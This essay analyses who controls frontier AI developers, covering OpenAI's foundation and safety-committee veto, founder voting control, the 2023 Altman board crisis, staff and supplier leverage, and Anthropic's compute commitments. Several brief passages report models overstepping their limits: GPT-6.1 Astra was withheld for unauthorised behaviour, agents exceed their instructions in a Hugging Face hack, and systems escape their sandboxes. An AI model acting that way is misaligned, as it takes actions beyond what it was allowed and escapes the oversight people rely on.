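OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company that sells ChatGPT but can appoint and remove all of its directors, a power that no single body has at Anthropic.

This right is part of a settlement that OpenAI reached in October 2025, when it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the attorneys general of both states are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Either could have opposed the conversion in court, but both agreed not to, on conditions. California's attorney general set out his conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed.

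Two of the conditions directly concern safety. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must weigh all of these interests against each other. The other condition concerns the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker explains that the memorandum lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

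This is a veto, and it is stronger than anything in Anthropic's published structure. But halting a release does not remove the model from OpenAI's own data centres, where the models behind the Hugging Face hack were running.

The committee's independence is the main worry. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the Foundation mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general tried to address this by requiring at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter,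 sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Two people can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the rest. The Foundation also has a financial interest of its own, even when its directors have none. Its 26% stake pays for its charitable work, so a long halt that reduced OpenAI's value would also reduce what the Foundation could give away.

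The settlement may not last. One person Fortune interviewed in June expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Since the conditions are an agreement with these two state officials, the officials or their elected successors could relax them.

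Most releases never reach this level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can still intervene, but it needs to know what the advisory group found and whether anyone disagreed. Aghion and Tirole would expect the employees who run the tests to hold most of the real authority, as long as their superiors trust them and are short of time.

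### Founders with extra votes

Founders control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX through shares with extra votes, and no trust or foundation sits above these companies. Extra-vote shares are a much older method of control, and they make it easier to say who would win a conflict.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. DeepMind's managers run the laboratory, but Alphabet's board can overrule them, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together replace the board. As of 2025, the two held slightly more than half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither had a majority alone, so if they disagreed, each would need the support of other shareholders. This made Alphabet one of the few founder-controlled developers where outsiders could conceivably settle a dispute between the founders.

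Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long held a majority of the shareholder votes by himself, also through shares that carry ten votes each. Shareholder activists spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, where no proposal could pass without his support. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan cites this as an example of what can happen when a founder ignores investors. The case also complicates the idea that protecting managers from shareholders protects the public, because here the shareholders were asking for more caution.

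According to Reuters, SpaceX's public share sale in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, while Anthropic's spread it among seven people. This difference could affect a decision about releasing a model. If three of Anthropic's founders objected to what Amodei wanted, he would have to win over some of the others in a shareholder vote. At SpaceX, colleagues who disagree with Musk can try to persuade him or leave.

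Such control has become common well beyond AI. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors keep buying the shares, though they may object to having no say.

Much less is public about the leading Chinese developers. Xiaomi has been listed in Hong Kong since 2018, and its founder, Lei Jun, holds shares that carry ten votes each. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. This suggests that the founders control both companies, but we cannot tell from share ownership alone how far the Chinese state could direct either man.

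### The release that OpenAI shelved

One of these structures faced a difficult case in September 2026, when OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model fell short of the company's bar, partly because of unauthorised behaviour.

That roughly explains why OpenAI held the model back, but not who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated would have made it after the Safety Advisory Group gave its recommendation. The model would stay inside the company unless its release was approved, and a refusal at any stage was enough to keep it there.

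At least three explanations fit the public facts. Altman may have looked at the results and decided for himself. Or Jain's staff may have recommended against release and Altman may have routinely accepted their advice, in which case he had formal authority but they had real authority. Or executives may have expected the Safety and Security Committee to halt the release and withdrawn the model first. The committee would then have determined the outcome without voting, much like the Congress in Bachrach and Baratz's example.

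These explanations lead to different predictions about the next model. If Altman decided alone, the next outcome depends on his judgement and how badly he needs a new product. If the safety staff have real authority, it depends on whether they keep their jobs and their access to him. If the committee's veto determined the outcome, the 2025 settlement is working and weakening it would be dangerous.

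The documents that would settle the question are the advisory group's recommendation, with its date and any dissent, and a record of what the committee knew and when. It would also help to know what "the bar" was, and whether it was set before testing. A threshold written down in advance commits the company to act on a failed test, whereas a company that decides how much unauthorised behaviour is too much after seeing the results is relying on its own discretion, even if it uses it well on this occasion. As Aprill complains, it is hard to know how well such a company is governed "because they're not required to make very much public".

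### Whether the legal form makes a difference

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) comes close to arguing that an AI company's legal structure hardly matters, because a foundation, a trust and a conventional corporation all lead to the same decisions. Her report for the AI Now Institute compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine whether a company's structure affects what it does. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but their legal forms differ, and OpenAI's has changed over time. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation under a foundation.

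She concludes that it makes little difference, because the companies all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She argues that frontier AI needs so much capital that each company has to keep investors interested, regardless of the commitments in its charter. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

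OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model that it could have sold isn't a clear counterexample, because Lévesque could reasonably say that it protected the company's long-term profits. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions inside their systems, and another incident soon after the Hugging Face hack could have been very expensive. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November.

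But that reply would work for almost any cautious decision. If restraint counts as good business whenever it might eventually pay off, no evidence could count against her claim. A fairer test would be whether a company gave up money it had little prospect of recovering, such as by permanently withholding a model that worked well and that customers wanted. One possible example comes from Anthropic, which says in its filing that it has chosen not to build image and video generators, although they would be commercially attractive, in order to save compute for research and safety. This could be a real sacrifice or a sensible decision by a company that makes its money elsewhere, and Anthropic was describing itself to potential investors.

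The small number of companies is a more serious problem. Each of the three currently has a different legal form, so the effects of that form are hard to separate from everything else about the company. OpenAI's history adds a comparison over time, but its costs, products and competitors changed along with its structure. All three companies are American, sell similar products and compete for many of the same customers. If they behave alike, legal form may be unimportant, or competition may currently overwhelm an effect that would be visible in a less competitive market.

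Alphabet is hard for Lévesque's explanation in particular to account for. It has long funded AI research from its advertising profits, so it has depended less on outside capital than the other two companies. If it is just as commercial as they are, the need to raise money can't be the only cause. Adding Meta and SpaceX to the comparison would help, since their founders are well protected from investors and don't answer to a foundation or trust. Meta's record on children's safety suggests that a founder with that protection may still put growth first by choice.

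Both arrangements are also new. Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026, and the attorneys general's conditions are little more than a year old. They are meant for rare cases in which executives want to go ahead and somebody else thinks the danger is too great. Lévesque is surely right that the companies compete for customers and capital like everyone else, but we can't learn much from their usual behavior about whether Anthropic's trustees would remove a director, or Kolter's committee would halt a launch, the first time it mattered.

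## Employees, voters and plaintiffs as a check on developers

The employees who made OpenAI's board take Sam Altman back in 2023 had no formal authority over the directors. But they could leave, and the company couldn't run without them. Voters and plaintiffs can't give orders to a developer either, but voters can turn down a data centre or elect a different politician, and plaintiffs can ask a judge to intervene.

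A threat to leave is much stronger when many colleagues would go too, but each person wants to know what the others will do before committing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how fragile this makes collective action. Among a hundred employees, one might be willing to sign a protest letter alone, a second only after one colleague has signed, a third after two, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine. All hundred then sign. But if the second person also needs two signatures, only the first person signs, even though opinion among the staff has hardly changed. The number of signatures is therefore an unreliable measure of how strongly employees feel.

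### Five days at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had been thinking about removing Sam Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

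On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner voted to remove Altman. The board had six members, so four votes was the minimum needed. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. They clearly had the right to do this, because the board belonged to a non-profit that governed all of OpenAI, and investors had no vote. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He later testified that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

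Over the weekend, the directors negotiated with Altman about his return and looked for alternatives. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. On Sunday the board chose a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch.

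On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter. They threatened to join the new group unless the directors reinstated both men, appointed two new independent directors and all resigned. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had positions for every OpenAI employee. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave an early count of more than 500 signatures out of roughly 770 staff. The total eventually reached 745, or 97% of staff, including Sutskever.

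The threat worked without anyone having to carry it out, and on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not rejoin the board at first. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. Altman and Taylor thanked the staff in messages to the company, and Altman noted that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

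### Why the directors gave way

The directors still had their formal authority on Tuesday. The board had only four members, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could outvote him. They could have kept Shear in the job indefinitely, but they couldn't make anybody work for him.

Without Microsoft's offer to hire the staff, Toner's reply to the executives might have been a good defence, because directors who would accept the end of OpenAI had little to fear from a walkout. But the offer meant that the staff could move together and go on building the same technology inside an ordinary corporation, with no non-profit board above them. For a director worried about advanced AI, this was arguably worse than having Altman back. The offer also made the threat to leave more believable, because employees could go without looking for work, which mattered especially to those whose visas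 depended on having an employer. In a post that Search Engine Journal reproduced, one signatory wrote that he and many colleagues in that position had signed.

The staff had real authority over who ran OpenAI that week, but partly because Microsoft, a much larger company, was ready to employ them all. Nadella, who testified that "we wanted to hang on to the band," was willing to hire them because he feared that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or going to Google or Elon Musk.

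OpenAI's board prepared badly, so its failure doesn't show that a board can never dismiss a popular chief executive. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the review found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had rushed, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and he hadn't thought to check with the other people involved. He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors might have succeeded if they had first gathered their own evidence, explained it to the staff and spoken to Microsoft.

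### Weak evidence about safety

There is little evidence for either half of a popular account of the crisis, in which a cautious board tried to stop a reckless chief executive and employees chose money over safety.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, so it is reasonable to want other evidence. But Toner's testimony is similar. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that she described a pattern of behaviour concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

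Safety was indirectly involved. One passage in Sutskever's memo concerned what Altman had told Murati about an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever has since admitted that he did not know whether the model went through that review. McCauley testified that the directors were not confident that the information they received was good enough for informed decisions, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. A board in that position can't supervise safety or anything else. This is a serious complaint, but it differs from a claim that the directors wanted a particular model stopped and Altman refused.

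The signatures are even harder to interpret. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors, a sale that Fortune (2023) judged "as good as dead" without Altman. Some may have signed for the money, some out of loyalty, and some because the board had not told them what Altman had done. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Others thought the company was about to collapse. Sutskever, who had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", testified that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati had supplied much of the material against Altman but also wanted him to stay, because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. If even the people most critical of Altman could want him back, we can infer very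 little from a signature about what the signatory thought of AI risk.

The revolt shows that staff can decide who runs a frontier developer, though they used that power to remove directors who were supposed to supervise the chief executive. A united staff could also refuse to train a model they considered dangerous, but there is no comparable example.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

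In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the first account, published on 1 October, that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI publicly accused them of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what the information was.

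The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

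Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule while trying to make the company safer, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly because it disliked what METR was learning. To decide between the accounts, we would need to know what the researchers shared, who authorised Korbak's contact with METR, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did something similar.

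Whatever the reason, the three had little bargaining power. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, and losing three of them does not stop a training run. Safety researchers also have less leverage than the engineers who keep a run going, who could stop it by walking out. When safety researchers walk out, the run continues with fewer people looking for faults in the model. Their refusal can delay a model only if their approval is required to go ahead.

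An employer can punish a few people much more easily than it can punish nearly everyone. Three dismissed OpenAI employees wrote that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at the company. If they are right, the harm goes beyond three lost jobs, because in Granovetter's threshold model each remaining employee now needs to see more names on a letter before signing it.

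Former employees can still appeal to courts and state officials. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. That makes his motives easier to trust than those of an employee who signed in 2023. Fortune reported that former staff also appealed to California's attorney general over OpenAI's restructuring. The attorney general later obtained the conditions behind the safety committee's veto, but it is unclear how much the former staff contributed.

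### Data-centre votes and opinion polls

Some people outside frontier developers have had a direct vote on the companies' buildings. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

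These votes can change whether and how a company builds in a particular place, but not what it trains in the data centres it already has, and a company that loses in one town can try the next. If enough towns refused, sites would become scarcer and compute would grow more slowly, which could matter a good deal to competing companies only a few months apart. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results shouldn't be counted as votes against superintelligence. A developer could meet all of those objections with a cleaner data centre that trained the same model.

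Austin cites a national poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The pause question combined two proposals, so we can't tell how many of the 63% wanted to pause AI development and how many wanted to pause construction. It is also easy to support a pause in a poll, and these results don't show how many people would change their vote over it, which a politician would want to know.

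Polls cannot stop a training run, but they can affect how legislators vote if those legislators expect to lose their seats by ignoring them. Democrats won back control of Congress in the November election, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. But before public opinion binds a developer, voters must elect legislators who will pass a bill, and the bill must survive any presidential veto. A company can train several models in that time.

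### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Citing California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

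This lawsuit is the only public effort described here that is aimed directly at training. If the plaintiffs won an injunction, a court order to stop, five of the most important developers would have to obey it or persuade a higher court to suspend it. But it is doubtful that they will win one. Under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they have themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm they fear is a future catastrophe. Congress has not banned any of these practices, so they must also convince a judge that a general business law already does. A Californian injunction also would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the companies would surely point this out.

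The plaintiffs' best evidence is what the companies' own executives have said about the dangers of AI. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry may treat the development of products that could "kill us all" as inevitable. That is a fair point, but it could make executives less candid, because the companies' lawyers will tell them to stop giving warnings if those warnings help plaintiffs win.

A lawsuit can make information public even if it fails. Musk asked a court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. But his case produced sworn testimony from Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Murati and Nadella, and we would know far less about November 2023 without it. Courthouse News reports that jurors also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates for the new board. If the non-profits' case gets far enough for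 their lawyers to demand internal documents, it could produce similar evidence about decisions on training and release, which the companies now describe only when they choose to.

### What happens to staff leverage when AI does the work

In 2023, 25 of OpenAI's 770 employees did not sign the letter. Without the others, each of them would have had to do the work of about 31 people to keep the company going at its old pace, which was impossible then. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research, so a future board or chief executive might find it easier to let the staff go.

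How much easier AI makes it for a company to withstand a walkout depends on whether the AI helps employees do their work or does the work without them. Suppose a company's staff produce 100 units of work a week, and AI tools triple what each person can do, raising output to 300. If half the staff then walk out, output falls by half, to 150. That is more than the company produced before it had the tools, but the company is at a disadvantage against rivals that have the same tools and all their staff. Suppose instead that the staff still produce 100 units and AI systems produce another 200 on their own. Output is again 300, but a walkout by half the staff cuts it by only 50, or a sixth. Even if everyone leaves, the company keeps two-thirds of its output.

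The leading developers are somewhere between these two cases and probably moving towards the second. OpenAI employs nearly six times as many people as it did in 2023, which suggests that it still finds them worth paying. People still decide which experiments get scarce compute, and developers need them to check systems that have escaped their sandboxes. Running a company's research with a handful of loyal employees would be an enormous risk, but executives who thought they were about to lose a race might take it.

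Automation could also increase the power of the few people it doesn't replace. If only twenty engineers can approve and supervise a large training run, each may be harder to replace than an ordinary programmer was in 2023, and a group that small can easily agree to act together. But executives choose the twenty and can afford to make them very rich. I expect this to favour the executives in most disputes, because they can find twenty people who agree with them far more easily than 700.

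 Governments that automate the work of soldiers and officials could escape refusals in much the same way.

Employees can also warn outsiders, and this power doesn't depend on how much of the work they do. The people who told Mills about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI only needed to have seen the models and be willing to talk. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will see each new model closely, and a company will have fewer potential witnesses to keep quiet.

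## Investors and suppliers on whom developers depend

A developer that replaced its staff with AI systems would need fewer people but more computers, and developers rent most of their computers. By Emerson's equation, a supplier's power over a developer depends on how much the developer needs what it sells and how hard that is to get elsewhere. Myers West argued in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that a handful of firms already controlled the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build AI at scale. Several of those firms also own large stakes in the developers they supply, but their contracts give them more influence than their shares do.

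### Large stakes without votes

Anthropic's biggest outside owners are Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each owns more than Anthropic's seven founders combined. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's November share sale, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion. Neither company can vote on general matters, because all their stock is in the non-voting Class N. If Amazon sells a share to an unrelated buyer, it normally becomes an ordinary voting share.

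Amazon could own much more of Anthropic, up to 23.6%, if it exchanged all its convertible notes for shares. These notes are loans it made to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, which it can exchange at a preset price of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). But Amazon can exchange them only while it holds no more than 12%, and it chose not to waive this cap for the share sale. Google's stake is also limited. If its latest purchase took it over an agreed threshold, the excess would become a loan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The companies may want to avoid looking like Anthropic's owners. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said this November that the stakes create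 "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation. Unlike the Foundation, it couldn't appoint directors, and it had given up its observer's seat on the board in 2024. Its influence came from contracts. Until January 2025, OpenAI had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft. After that, Microsoft had the right to match any rival's offer. It gave up that right in the October settlement, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, so it could go on selling them even if OpenAI's staff walked out, as they threatened to in 2023.

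SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. In February 2026, SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of them depends entirely on either.

States have also invested through sovereign wealth funds. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's funding round in May (GIC, 2026), and Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part. The trust and the founders fill all seven seats on Anthropic's board, so none of these funds can appoint a director, and their main leverage is that Anthropic may want more money from them later.

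### What a stock-exchange listing changes

Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic now depends less on its suppliers for money because it can also raise it from the public. Listing also spreads ownership. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for private individuals. Many more people will own shares indirectly when index funds and pension plans buy them. But nobody can take over the company without the founders' consent.

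A listed company must publish its results every quarter, and its senior executives must publicly report their own trades. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), for example, shows that Anthropic's finance chief sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at about $90 to $92 each, after buying them at $1.30. The stock had opened at $111.50 eight days earlier. Founders with majority control don't have to fear dismissal when the share price falls, but a lower price makes new capital more expensive and their employees poorer.

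Investors can sue over misleading statements, so a company preparing to list must disclose some things it might prefer to keep quiet. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that this language was new. But a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

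A stock market listing does not reveal everything. Anthropic blacked out prices and revenue targets in the contracts it published. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic had promised about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus.

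### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, reporters and analysts put its compute commitments at between $417 billion and about $800 billion because they were counting different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) described the $417 billion as future leases of compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) called it a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but also reported that it involved various providers and terms of one to 20 years, which sounds more like the sum of many leases. Forlini's higher total of up to $567 billion includes capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

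*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) began with cloud purchases and then added chip leases. Mowshowitz roughly estimated the total, which Anthropic had left blank and filled in on 2 November.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future compute and infrastructure leases | Hoffman and colleagues |
| $542–567 billion | Those leases plus capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
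| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | Outside estimate of all commitments | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total on 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's total on 10 November | EconoTimes |

The last figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), is the best one to use, but it may be incomplete. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic's table of obligations omits $125–150 billion of Google chip capacity for 2028 to 2031, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

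Anthropic's bills rise quickly. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. After the first year, the bills average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times annual revenue at that rate. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it can easily afford the first year, but it would need a great deal of growth to afford the later ones.

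In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's spending promises at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $300 billion to the cloud company Oracle, but that total mixed signed contracts with preliminary agreements. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, which is much closer to Anthropic's $451.6 billion for nearly the same period.

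### Bills that arrive whether or not a model is released

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it pays the difference. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice, and in June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

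This incentive would affect the most cautious executive as much as the greediest. During a six-week delay like the one Amodei disclosed, about $8 billion of Anthropic's commitments would fall due. Most of that money wouldn't be wasted, because Anthropic could still use the computers to serve existing models or do research. A delay would be more expensive if it lasted long enough for customers to move to a rival, because Anthropic would lose their revenue and still have to pay its bills.

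Some of Anthropic's funding depends more directly on revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. An executive deciding whether to hold back a profitable model may have to consider what Google will do if sales fall short. The funding condition would then give Google more influence than an ordinary minority vote.

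The chip company Broadcom offers Anthropic credit by accepting up to $42 billion of notes in place of chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. Deferring rent reduces the pressure on Anthropic to earn revenue now but increases it later.

Avoiding long commitments is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. This spending was a main reason Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth. If Anthropic has kept to that, the pressure is weaker than the totals suggest,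 but outsiders can't check the company's forecast.

### Why suppliers can't easily walk away

These commitments also tie the supplier to the developer. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about 19% of the $578 billion of future cloud business that Amazon had under contract in September. Amazon gets paid only if it delivers the capacity, and cutting Anthropic off would hurt the value of Amazon's stake in the company, worth about $161 billion. Seven suppliers, including Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, have also tied themselves more closely to Anthropic by agreeing to buy $26 billion of its non-voting stock.

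Amazon still depends less on Anthropic than Anthropic does on Amazon. While compute is scarce, Amazon could probably rent the same machines to somebody else, but Anthropic would struggle to replace them. Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. Lichtenberg reports that their marketplaces' share of its sales rose from 11% in 2023 to about 44% in the nine months to September 2026. Anthropic warns that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete with it, neither of which would require them to break a contract.

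SpaceX has fewer reasons to be patient, because it develops its own frontier models and was not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic's stock in November. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed a contract to sell Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since expanded their dealings to as much as $120.5 billion. If the newer contracts have the same clause, Elon Musk could give a competitor three months to replace a large part of its computing power, though he would give up a lot of revenue.

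Anthropic has tried to reduce its suppliers' power over it. It built software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it has begun leasing equipment for its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. In Emerson's terms, it is finding alternatives. But an alternative helps only if it has spare capacity, and a developer that already uses all the capacity it gets from four suppliers can't lose one without slowing down.

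### From ASML to Nvidia

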